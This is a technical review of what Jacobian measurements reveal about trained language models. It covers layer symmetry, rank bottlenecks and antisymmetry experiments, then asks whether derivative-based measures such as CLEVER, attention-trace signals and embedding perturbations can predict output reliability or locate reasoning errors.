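so an antisymmetric part can only make the reported value larger. If A is as small in the SiT models as in DnCNN or DRUNet, the effect is probably slight. If it isn't, some of the apparent increase in the eigenvalues could be a training error instead of a better estimate of the covariance. Comparing ‖Jv‖ with vᵀJv would help to tell the two apart, and it wouldn't require any further passes through the network.

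## What do the layer Jacobians of trained language models look like?

In the language models measured so far, the layer Jacobian J is far from symmetric in early layers and becomes more symmetric with depth. Most of this trend seems to come from the residual stream, which carries each layer's input forward unchanged, rather than from what the layers compute. Few measurements of the symmetric part S exist, and they cover only part of a layer.

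A transformer block's Jacobian is square and has the form J = I + R. The identity I comes from the residual stream passing through the block unchanged, and R is the Jacobian of what the attention and feed-forward (MLP) parts add to it. Adding I to R leaves its antisymmetric part A unchanged and raises each eigenvalue of its symmetric part by 1. If R is small enough, J is nearly symmetric even when R is not.

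### The trend with depth

Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 32 layers each, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42. For every layer, they averaged the exact Jacobians over 1,000 Wikipedia passages and applied two measures to the average.

The first, self-alignment, compares the input directions that J stretches most with the output directions they turn into. Let the columns of V be the 64 leading input directions and those of U the 64 leading output directions, from the singular value decomposition of J. Self-alignment is

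‖VᵀU‖²/64 (in Frobenius norm).

It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace. For two random subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, it is about 64/4,096, or 0.016.

The second measure, the Henrici departure from normality, is

√(‖J‖² − Σ|λᵢ|²)/‖J‖,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of J. It is 0 for a normal matrix. For the matrix from the second section with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), the departure is 0.99, and self-alignment, using one leading direction instead of 64, is 0.04.

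In Llama, self-alignment rose from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29, while the departure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The averages for early, middle and late layers show the same trend in the other models:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B before training | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

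Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as dominated by rotation and the late ones as nearly symmetric, but neither self-alignment nor departure from normality distinguishes the symmetric part S from the antisymmetric part A. For example, a 4 × 4 antisymmetric matrix can make a quarter turn in one plane while stretching it fivefold, and a quarter turn in another plane without stretching it. Its two leading input directions span the same plane as its two leading output directions, so its self-alignment is 1, and it is normal, so its departure from normality is 0. A symmetric matrix can have the same values. The values for early layers show that J's leading input directions differ from its leading output directions, which isn't the same as rotation.

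They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation at every depth. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with Gaussian entries has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so about 99% of its eigenvalues are complex, and adding the identity doesn't change their imaginary parts. The complex eigenvalues prove that J isn't exactly symmetric in any layer, but we can infer little from their number about how strong the rotation is or whether training produced it.

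### How much of the symmetry comes from the identity?

Suppose R has rows (0, r) and (0, 0). R maps the second coordinate to the first, so its self-alignment is 0 for every r. But the self-alignment of J = I + R is 4/(4 + r²), which is 0.04 for r = 10 and 0.94 for r = 0.5, so J can look symmetric just because R is small.

This seems to be most of what happens in Llama. The ratio of R's norm to J's norm fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. In the 2 × 2 example, choosing r to match these two values raises the self-alignment of I + R from 0.14 to 0.85. The self-alignment of Llama's R stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. This low self-alignment supports the identity as the explanation for J's symmetry, although Fernando and Guitchounts write that it rules that explanation out. They also write that J's symmetry follows the falling ratio as the identity increasingly dominates.

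The same ratio limits A. Since A comes entirely from R, its share of J's squared norm can't exceed the square of the ratio, which is 27% (0.518²) where the ratio is lowest and 93% where it is highest. If R's squared norm were split evenly between its symmetric and antisymmetric parts, as in a large random matrix, A's share would be 13% and 46% respectively.

The untrained OLMo model is also evidence that the symmetry comes from the identity term. Its random weights make R small, so J is close to I in every layer after the first. Training lowered self-alignment at all depths, but least in the late layers, so their symmetry is left over from initialization rather than produced by training.

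### Which parts of a block stretch a perturbation?

Jaca and colleagues (July 2026) measured the Jacobians of the MLP and attention parts of each block separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Both Jacobians had a spectral norm above 1 in every layer. The MLP Jacobian's average squared stretch over random directions was also above 1, except in the first few layers. The MLP's spectral norm and average squared stretch both increased towards the end of the network. Results for a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, were qualitatively the same.

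An MLP that stretches more with depth may seem to conflict with an R that matters less. The likely explanation is normalisation. Before each part of a block, the model divides the state x by its root-mean-square size s. The Jacobian of this step, leaving out any learned scaling, is

(1/s)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

which removes the component of a perturbation along x and divides the rest by s. If the MLP stretches a perturbation tenfold but s is 20, the MLP's contribution to R is only half as long as the original perturbation.

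The state also gets much longer with depth. Liang (2026), in *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, fed random tokens to Llama 3.1 8B and found that the residual stream's length increased 89-fold from start to finish, compared with 76-fold to 155-fold in four other models. An MLP with the same weights would therefore contribute far less to R at the end of the network than at the beginning.

Jaca and colleagues found that the spectral norm of attention's Jacobian grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, N. Copying could account for part of this growth. If all N tokens attend only to the first one, a perturbation of the first token appears N times in the output, and its total length grows by a factor of √N. Jaca and colleagues argue that mixing tokens with fixed attention weights can't lengthen a perturbation beyond what the value and output weights allow, so any further stretching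 must come from changes in the attention weights. This is true of the largest change at any one token, but not of the total length over all tokens, which is what they measured.

They also followed small perturbations of the input through the whole network. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last layers. Where they had levelled off, their size was proportional to their initial size, so the linear approximation works well there.

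The shrinking in the final layers gives some indirect evidence about S, which is now the symmetric part of R. As the second section showed, a block changes the squared length of a perturbation v by 2vᵀSv + ‖Rv‖². The second term is never negative, so v can shrink only if vᵀSv is negative. If the measured distance covers the whole perturbed state, S must have negative eigenvalues in those layers.

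### A bottleneck of about seven directions

To see how a perturbation travels through the whole stack, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians together. They summarised the singular values σᵢ of the product by its effective rank. If pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A matrix that stretches n directions equally and flattens all the others has an effective rank of n.

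For Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. For Gemma's 42 layers it was 5.9. For OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 to 56 afterwards, depending on the version of the calculation. Training therefore created most of the bottleneck. (For OLMo's products, they kept only the 512 largest singular values, so the figure of 326 is probably too low.)

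A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the response to a random perturbation. The smaller responses may still carry information that the model uses. For example, a network that stretched seven of 4,096 input directions a thousandfold and preserved the length of the rest would have an effective rank of 7.1, although no direction would have shrunk. Llama's effective rank of seven therefore doesn't imply Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of its 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end".

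They then tested whether non-normality causes the bottleneck. Any square matrix can be written as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q\*,

where Q preserves lengths, Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. This is the Schur decomposition, and N is zero exactly when J is normal. Removing N from every layer therefore makes the layers normal without changing their eigenvalues. The table shows the effective rank of the whole stack:

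| Model | N removed | As trained | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing N from R instead of J gave similar results, so the identity isn't responsible for this effect. But an effective rank of 45 out of 4,096 is still low, so much of the bottleneck in Llama and Gemma remains even without non-normality.

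N reduces the effective rank only if it has the right structure. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced N with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. Adding a random matrix generally changes the eigenvalues, although they describe this control as preserving them, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of N's structure. A second control preserves the eigenvalues by keeping Λ and N, but gives each layer a random Q, which destroys any coordination between the layers' coordinates. The effective rank was then 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo. The bottleneck in OLMo therefore depends on this coordination, and the non-normality of the individual layers isn't enough to produce it.

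These results concern only products of matrices. Fernando and Guitchounts didn't run a language model with N removed, so the test doesn't show that the model needs N to predict text.

### One token and an average matrix

As described in the third section, each layer received only the last token of a passage, so these Jacobians leave out how attention weights respond to a perturbation. Using a single token also means that the MLP's Jacobian is taken at a state the model wouldn't normally reach. In real text, attention adds a blend of information from earlier tokens before the MLP acts, but here it adds information from the last token alone.

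Averaged Jacobians may also look more symmetric than the individual ones, because the identity part of J is the same for every passage while the parts of R that vary partly cancel out. For example, if R has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) for one passage and (0, −2) and (0, 0) for another, each J has a self-alignment of 0.5, but the average J is the identity, with a self-alignment of 1. Fernando and Guitchounts computed singular values for each passage separately, but used the averaged Jacobians for the eigenvalues, self-alignment and departure.

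Ostrow and colleagues (October 2026) compared average and individual Jacobians in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used 96 texts from 16 datasets, including news, poems, recipes, computer code and Wikipedia articles in six languages. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians, each from one token's state at the middle block to the next token's state at the last block. The residual stream carries each token's state forward only to the same token, so these matrices don't share an identity term that would make them look alike.

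As the first section mentioned, the singular values of the average differed from those of the individual matrices. Ostrow and colleagues also plotted the subspaces spanned by the 100 leading input and output directions, and used these plots as further evidence that the average isn't typical. They don't give a single number for the size of the mismatch.

Averaging can hide a regular pattern. Suppose every Jacobian stretches the same three directions by factors of 4, 2 and 1, but the factors are randomly assigned to the directions for each text. Each matrix has a clear leading direction, but the average stretches all three by 7/3, so the response looks more evenly spread than it is. If instead the Jacobians share a few strong directions and differ in the rest, averaging makes the shared ones stand out more. Without the individual products, we can't tell which effect is larger in the bottleneck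 measurements.

An averaged Jacobian is useful for some purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses a Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts and all later tokens to list the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say. The averaging is meant to remove whatever is specific to one text.

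Ostrow and colleagues measured how much of a direction's effect remains after this averaging. For an input direction v, they divide the length of the average response by the average length of the responses. This ratio, the context coherence, is 1 if v has the same effect in every text and 0 if the effects cancel out. In all four models, the directions that the average Jacobian stretched most were more coherent than random ones, and coherence was lower for directions it stretched less. An average Jacobian therefore represents the individual ones best along its own leading directions, and is a poor guide to how strongly the model responds to other directions in a particular text.

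### Eigenvalues of the symmetric part

No published study appears to examine the eigenvalues of S, layer by layer, for whole transformer blocks. The closest study, *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026), covers the MLP's contribution to R, including the normalisation before it, but leaves out attention and the identity.

Each hidden unit of an MLP responds to one direction u in the residual stream and adds a multiple of another direction w. The MLP's Jacobian is the sum of wuᵀ over all the units. Its trace is the sum of w·u, which also equals the sum of the eigenvalues of S. A unit with a negative w·u counteracts the changes that activate it.

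Oh and colleagues trained models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters and averaged the Jacobians over many inputs. In the largest model, about 83% of the units had a negative w·u, up from half before training. In blocks 5 through 21, negative eigenvalues accounted for more than 90% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S. That share was about half when they shuffled the writers among the readers, which keeps all the weights but breaks up the pairs. The exceptions were the first block of the 124-million-parameter model and the last block of OLMo-1B, an existing model measured for comparison.

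Fernando and Guitchounts' results for Llama are consistent with this. In layers 5 to 19, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues of the average J had a magnitude above 1. The rest have real parts of at most 1, so the corresponding eigenvalues of R have real parts of at most 0. The middle layers of both models therefore seem to counteract most changes.

But this doesn't establish that the middle layers shrink every perturbation, for three reasons:

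- A share of squared eigenvalues can hide many positive ones. One eigenvalue of −10 and a hundred of 0.3 would put 92% of the total on the negative side.
- The largest eigenvalue of an average S is never greater than the average of the largest eigenvalues. S can therefore have a positive eigenvalue for every text even if the average has none.
- A block acts in one step of fixed size. If R = −3I, all the eigenvalues of S are −3, but J = −2I, which doubles every perturbation.

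Computing the largest eigenvalue of S and the spectral norm of J for each text would answer the question for a given model and set of texts. The power iteration described in the third section could compute both without building the matrices.

### Does the antisymmetric part stabilise a small Qwen model?

Liang claims that the antisymmetric part of the MLP's Jacobian rotates the state away from the direction of fastest growth, and so keeps the residual stream from growing out of control.

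An antisymmetric part can in principle reduce growth over many layers even when it increases the largest stretch of a single layer. Suppose that every layer has J = I + S, where S is diagonal with entries 0.5 and −0.5, so each layer multiplies one coordinate by 1.5 and the other by 0.5. After ten layers, the largest stretch is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Adding an antisymmetric part with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0) raises the largest stretch of a single layer from 1.50 to 1.62, but lowers the largest stretch after ten layers to 10.1, because it keeps turning perturbations away from the direction that grows. This wouldn't help if S stretched both coordinates equally, since perturbations would then grow equally in every direction and the antisymmetric part would only add to their length.

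Liang tested the claim on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 28 layers. Its MLPs have two matrices that read from the residual stream, W_gate and W_up, and one that writes to it, W_down. Liang made the MLP symmetric by replacing W_up with W_gate and W_down with the transpose of W_gate. The residual stream then exploded. In two further versions, Liang replaced the new W_down with a random antisymmetric or a random symmetric matrix of the same spectral norm:

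| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Final length of the residual stream |
|---|---|
| Intact | 815 |
| Symmetric MLP weights | 9,880,199 |
| Random antisymmetric W_down | 7,680 |
| Random symmetric W_down | 23,269 |

The random symmetric matrix reduced the length 425-fold, and the random antisymmetric one reduced it by only another factor of three, or about 4% per layer. Liang takes this difference between the last two rows as proof that antisymmetry is what stabilises the network, but most of the improvement must come from something the two random matrices share, probably that neither writes back along the directions that W_gate reads.

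An antisymmetric W_down does not give the MLP an antisymmetric Jacobian either, because the Jacobian also contains the reading matrices and the activation slopes. If those together rotated vectors by 90 degrees and W_down rotated them back, the product would be the identity, which is symmetric and makes every perturbation grow. It is also unclear how the replacement was possible, because an antisymmetric matrix must be square and W_down isn't.

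The first replacement has a more basic problem, which is that it changed S as well as removing the antisymmetric part of the MLP's weights. In the altered MLP, a hidden unit that receives a strong positive input a writes roughly a² back along the direction it read. Its slope is about 2a, which can be very large, while the slope for negative inputs never falls below −0.4. S therefore gets large positive eigenvalues, and the MLP tends to push the state further in the direction it already points. In the models that Oh and colleagues measured, most units do the opposite. This reversal could easily have caused the explosion, in which case the explosion is not evidence of what A does in the intact network.

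Liang's other results also make A an unlikely explanation by itself. Setting W_down to the transpose of W_up while leaving W_gate unchanged preserves a substantial antisymmetric part, but the longest state in Qwen3-0.6B still grew from 705 to about 610,000. When Liang imposed the same constraint from the start of training, models with 600 million and 1 billion parameters trained normally, with only slightly higher losses. Liang therefore limits the claim to networks altered after training.

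Even there, the effect varies between models. Making the MLP weights symmetric multiplied the growth of the residual stream by 78 to 1,541 in four models, but had almost no effect in Gemma-3-1B. Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any layer can add. This is a likelier reason for the exception than the one Liang gives, a limit on the size of Gemma's logits.

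The experiment does show that replacing a trained MLP's weights with a symmetric set can change the size of the residual stream. Liang measured only that size, and notes that the random replacements carry no meaning and that nothing implies they restore the model's ability to predict text. To isolate the effect of A, one would have to hold S at its values in the intact network, scale A up and down in each layer's Jacobian, and compare how perturbations grow through the stack. Fernando and Guitchounts' test has this form but uses N instead of A, and removing N also changes S.

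## Can Jacobian measures show whether an output is reliable?

The Jacobian J can show whether an output would stay about the same if the input changed slightly, but by itself it can't show whether the output is correct or whether the input resembles the training data. Measures based on derivatives have helped predict language models' errors in some tests, but how well they work depends heavily on the model and the kind of error.

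### Three meanings of "reliable"

Whether a small change in the input changes the predicted class depends only on the network. The linearised distance to the class boundary can be used to estimate whether it will, and a bound on J throughout a neighbourhood can guarantee that it won't.

A stable output can still be wrong, because correctness also depends on the world. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has J = 0 at every input, so no perturbation can change its answer, but it is wrong about every dog. This also happens in trained networks. Novak and colleagues' networks misclassified some images at which the Jacobian norm was tiny, and many of Zhang and Karniadakis's turbulence models had a negative stability index but didn't produce an accurate flow.

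A large J isn't a sign of error either. Changing one digit in a sum changes the right answer, so a model has to be sensitive to every digit to answer correctly. Similarly, the better image generators in Graikos and colleagues' experiments had larger leading eigenvalues.

Sensitivity to a change in the input proves an error if we know that the change doesn't affect the right answer. Suppose a model is asked the same question in ten wordings. If six of the answers agree and the other four agree on something else, at most six can be right. If all ten agree, they could still all be wrong. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) describes several methods that use changes in the output under small edits to the input as a sign of uncertainty. Its own method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works for models that only return text.

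A small Jacobian norm doesn't prove that an input resembles the training data. In a ReLU network with no additive constants, multiplying an input by 1,000 multiplies all the scores, and therefore the classification margin, by 1,000 but leaves J unchanged. The new input may be far brighter than any training image, yet its classification is more stable than before. The Jacobian norm may still carry some statistical information about familiarity, since it fell near training images in Novak and colleagues' digit classifier.

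### What happens if all the logits double?

Doubling all of a classifier's logits changes most measures of sensitivity but none of the classifier's decisions, because the largest logit stays the largest. Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The gap between its logits is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Doubling the logits raises the gap to 4.39 and changes the probabilities to 0.988 and 0.012.

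The softmax Jacobian contains the derivatives of the probabilities p with respect to the logits. It equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is

1 − Σpᵢ².

If w, the gradient of the gap with respect to the input, originally has length 4, doubling the logits has these effects:

| Quantity | Original logits | Doubled logits |
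|---|---|---|
| Trace of the softmax Jacobian | 0.18 | 0.024 |
| Length of w | 4 | 8 |
| Length of the top probability's input gradient, p(1 − p)‖w‖ | 0.36 | 0.096 |
| Linearised distance to the boundary, g/‖w‖ | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The network's logits are now twice as sensitive, but its probabilities are almost four times less sensitive. The linearised distance doesn't change because g and ‖w‖ both double.

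Rescaling can even change which of two inputs looks more sensitive. Suppose one input has a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 1, and another has a gap of 3 and a gradient of length 4. Their probability gradients have lengths of 0.197 and 0.181, so the first input looks slightly more sensitive. Halving all the logits, as sampling from a language model at a temperature of 2 does, changes these lengths to 0.118 and 0.298. The second input now looks much more sensitive, although the distances are still 1 and 0.75.

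Measures of how evenly J stretches different directions, such as its effective rank, don't depend on its overall scale. This makes them easier to compare between networks, but they can't bound how far an output moves. One of Katende's theorems bounds the average squared output change by the exponential of the entropy of J's singular values, times a constant that depends only on the number of outputs. The theorem can't be right as stated, because multiplying the network's outputs by 10 multiplies the squared change by 100 but doesn't change the entropy.

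### Small gradients close to a boundary

As the section on classification margins showed, the linearised distance is too large if the gradient gets steeper towards the boundary, and the error can be enormous. Suppose a classifier has one input x and its logit gap is tanh(50(x − 0.1)). At x = 0.3 the gap is almost exactly 1, and the boundary is 0.2 away. But tanh is nearly flat there, so the slope is about 0.0000004 and the linearised distance is about 2.4 million. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to 1 and the computed slope is exactly zero.

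CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, is meant to avoid this problem by also computing gradients of the logit gap at random points within a radius R of the input. It uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest gradient norm L within that radius, then puts the estimate into the earlier formula for a guaranteed distance, min(R, g/L).

With R = 0.25 in the tanh example, a large enough sample would include slopes close to 50 near the boundary. The score would then be about 0.02, safely below the true distance of 0.2.

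This works only if the samples include some of the steep places. Goodfellow (2018) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. If each input to a classifier that small perturbations can easily fool is first rounded to one of 255 brightness levels, the image hardly changes, so the classifier remains easy to fool. But the rounding function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, which the samples almost never hit. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER gives the classifier the best possible score.

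CLEVER assumes that the function has a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase doesn't. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If each ramp takes up a trillionth of a step, then even 204,800 sampled images with 150,528 numbers each have only about a 3% chance of containing a single number on a ramp. (If one did land on a ramp, it would find a slope of around a trillion and the score would drop to almost zero, which would be just as uninformative.)

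Goodfellow's example is a case of gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. The gradients can be too small, too noisy, or pointed in the wrong direction. Masking can also arise by accident, for example when units saturate.

Several of the researchers who developed CLEVER replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They point out that CLEVER uses logits, so saturated probabilities don't affect it, and that sampling is likely to escape small regions with masked gradients. For staircases, they use an existing technique called backward pass differentiable approximation, which keeps the rounding of the input on the forward pass but ignores it on the backward pass. They argue that this is legitimate because CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what their network does to its inputs.

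They tested the technique on 100 ImageNet photographs and a 121-layer network, with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The table gives the average scores for three choices of rival class, along with the average distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded:

| Rival class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | Attack distance |
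|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most likely | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so masking no longer made the network look more robust. This solves the problem in the staircase example, at least for a user who knows about the staircase.

It doesn't answer Goodfellow's other objection, that CLEVER fails silently. A user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the samples missed the steep places. CLEVER only estimates L from samples, so its score isn't a guaranteed distance. Weng and colleagues also derived a version that uses second derivatives. Its average scores were similar to the original's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because both versions rely on random samples and can miss the same places.

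*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and calls for a way to measure it, much as validation accuracy measures overfitting. One simple check is to move the input a realistic distance and compare the actual change in the gap with the change the gradient predicts. A large difference shows that the gradient is unreliable at that distance, but a small difference in a few directions doesn't rule out a nearby boundary in another direction.

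### Do Jacobian measures predict which networks do well?

A measure that gives little information about a single output might still predict which networks perform better overall. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested whether over 40 measures predicted generalisation. One was the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the spectral norm of J. Measures based on the size of the weights often predicted poorly, and some correlated with generalisation in the opposite direction to the one expected. Measures of how flat the loss is around the trained weights predicted it best.

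*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) argues that averages over many networks can hide failures. It examines changes to one training setting at a time and finds that every measure fails for some of them. A Jacobian measure that does well on average may therefore still rank the next pair of networks incorrectly.

Chung and Kim's study of 26 image encoders, described in the first section, tested J itself more recently. The pictures to be matched shared no colours, so matching depended on the positions of the shapes. The effective rank of J (defined in the first section) correlated with accuracy at 0.69, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for three measures of how widely the encoders' output vectors were spread.

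The effective rank alone accounted for 47% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the encoders' scores on a second test, judging whether two pictures had the same arrangement, raised this to 78%, or 71% when Chung and Kim predicted each encoder's accuracy from the other 25. Both MAE models scored 50% on the second test, no better than guessing, which helps to explain why they did poorly at matching despite their high effective rank.

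Training seems to cause the differences in effective rank. Before training, the same 26 designs had similar ranks, and these didn't predict accuracy. However, the three encoders with the highest ranks are also the three most accurate, and all three use the same convolutional design, ResNet-50, so the 26 encoders aren't independent tests. Without these three, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is 0.46 instead of 0.69.

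Chung and Kim also compared 13 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on natural photographs. The models had to tell correct captions from ones with an object or attribute swapped, replaced or added. The effective rank again correlated at 0.69 with accuracy. Because these models share a training method, this is better evidence that the relationship doesn't just reflect differences between families of encoders. The relationship still applies to models and not to individual images.

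### Attention patterns and correct answers

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a derivative can predict if an answer is right. Each attention head in a language model assigns weights to earlier tokens by applying softmax to relevance scores. Ostmeier and colleagues computed the trace of this softmax's Jacobian, 1 − Σpᵢ², where the pᵢ are the attention weights. They averaged the trace over all heads and tokens and predicted that answers with a higher average would more often be wrong.

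They reason that a large trace means further training could easily change the attention pattern, so the model may not have properly learned what it needs for the answer. They tested this with 1,000 trivia questions and five checkpoints saved during the training of a small model. For the questions the model learned best between two checkpoints, the trace fell by about 0.0035 more than for typical questions, a small but statistically clear difference.

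The main test covered five models and five sets of questions on general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and fact-checking. The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.736 for the attention measure and 0.646 for token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. The results for individual models varied widely:

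| Model | Attention measure | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

The attention measure was much better for the Qwen models but almost useless for Llama, where token entropy worked fairly well. Ostmeier and colleagues note that Llama is the only one of the five models that doesn't write out its reasoning first, but they leave open why the measure did poorly on it.

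One possible reason is length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has a trace of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.96 for 26 tokens and 0.998 for 500. Long reasoning could therefore raise the average trace, and models may reason for longer when a question is hard. The models also had to stop after 768 tokens, and Ostmeier and colleagues removed the cut-off answers only from the data for training classifiers. Cut-off answers are the longest and are probably almost always wrong. The nine comparison measures didn't include length, so it is hard to tell how much of the result length explains.

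They also trained a classifier on each head's value. It scored 0.867 on new questions from the same dataset, but on other datasets it did no better than the plain average across heads. The direction of the effect carries over between subjects better than the pattern across individual heads does.

This Jacobian measures how the attention weights respond to their own relevance scores, whereas the J of the previous sections measures how an output responds to the input. As Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't determine how much training would change a head, because that also depends on the gradient that reaches the head.

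### Finding the step where reasoning goes wrong

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, used something closer to the input Jacobian. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers. They added a little random noise to all the embeddings of a question and its answer, 20 times over, and measured how much the log-probability of each answer token varied. To first order, this variance is

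σ²‖∇ log p‖²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the gradient is taken with respect to the earlier tokens' embeddings.

One of their examples is a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Claire swaps with the right midfielder, but the model writes that Claire is now the left midfielder. The model gave "left" a probability of 0.773. Adding noise reduced this to 0.696 and raised the probability of "right". A later sentence begins with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252, and noise barely changed this, to 0.248. The low probability didn't indicate a mistake, because "After" or "Now" would have worked equally well. In this example, sensitivity to noise was a better sign of a mistake than low probability.

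An adversarial version moves all the embeddings one small step in the direction that makes the whole answer less likely, then measures how much each token's log-probability falls. It needs one backward and one forward pass, which took 0.28 seconds for an answer that took 12.8 seconds to generate.

To test both versions, Wen and colleagues collected answers with reasoning errors and treated each sentence as a step. A language model, GPT-5.6, marked the first wrong step, and people who checked 180 of these labels agreed with 94%. The table shows how often the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps that a method rated most uncertain:

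| Questions and model | Token probability | Best other baseline | Random noise | Adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama | 19% | 27% | 40% | 45% |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 21% | 31% | 33% | 35% |
| Mathematics, Mistral | 16% | 28% | 31% | 34% |
| Logic, Llama | 21% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Logic, Qwen | 27% | 31% | 38% | 40% |
| Logic, Mistral | 15% | 25% | 28% | 35% |
| Graduate-level science, gpt-oss-20b | 21% | 23% | 26% | 32% |
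| Graduate-level science, Qwen3.5 | 23% | 30% | 29% | 36% |

The adversarial version was the best method in every row and clearly beat token probability in nearly all of them, but its lead over the best other baseline was sometimes small. For mathematics and logic, each figure comes from 300 answers and has a margin of error of up to about 6 percentage points, so the four-point lead for Qwen in mathematics could be due to chance. Even in the best case, the method missed more than half of the first wrong steps.

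The method did worse on factual errors. When the models wrote biographies of celebrities, the best way to find false claims was to generate several versions and check which claims recurred. This reached AUROC scores of 0.78 to 0.89, while the perturbation scores had far lower AUROCs. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts often have little connection to the preceding text, so a small disturbance to that text would have little effect on them.

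Confidence probably matters too. If a model is choosing between two tokens, the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability is

∇ log p = (1 − p)w,

where w is the gradient of their logit gap. For a token with a probability of 0.999, w would have to be 227 times as long as it is for "left" to give the same score. A model that is confidently wrong can therefore get a very low score, for the same reason that doubling the logits made probabilities look less sensitive.

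The scores also don't measure whether an answer as a whole is reliable. Wen and colleagues designed them to rank the steps within one answer, and warn that scores may not be comparable between questions. In their practical test, they first picked out unreliable answers by asking each question several times, then used the scores to decide which steps GPT-5.6 should check. For Llama on 100 precalculus problems, checking the top 10% of steps raised accuracy from 43% with majority voting to 51%. Choosing the steps by token probability instead left it at 43%.

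### Do derivatives add anything to output probabilities?

A model already computes output probabilities when it generates an answer, so a Jacobian measure is worth computing only if it predicts reliability better than they do or improves predictions when combined with them. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) describes the probability of the chosen token as the state of the art for multiple-choice questions. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) presents a score that uses only the top probabilities from several sampled answers and outperformed existing methods on free-form questions. But *Inv-Entropy* notes that models can be "confidently wrong", with probabilities that greatly understate their uncertainty.

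Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, combine a Jacobian term with other quantities. They prove a bound on hallucination risk that grows with the norms of the Jacobians at each generation step. Because they consider these Jacobians impractical to compute for large models, their score uses substitutes:

det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²,

where σ_max is meant to represent the largest Jacobian norm of any step, and K is a matrix that compares the effects of weight changes on different inputs, with κ the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. The score did better than 11 other methods, with AUROC scores of up to 0.82 on mathematics problems and 0.85 on questions with supporting documents.

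These results don't show that the Jacobian term helps, because Zeng and colleagues report how σ_max and κ together relate to performance, but not how σ_max does alone. It is also puzzling that the score adds both det(K) and σ_max, since according to their theory a larger det(K) lowers the risk and a larger σ_max raises it.

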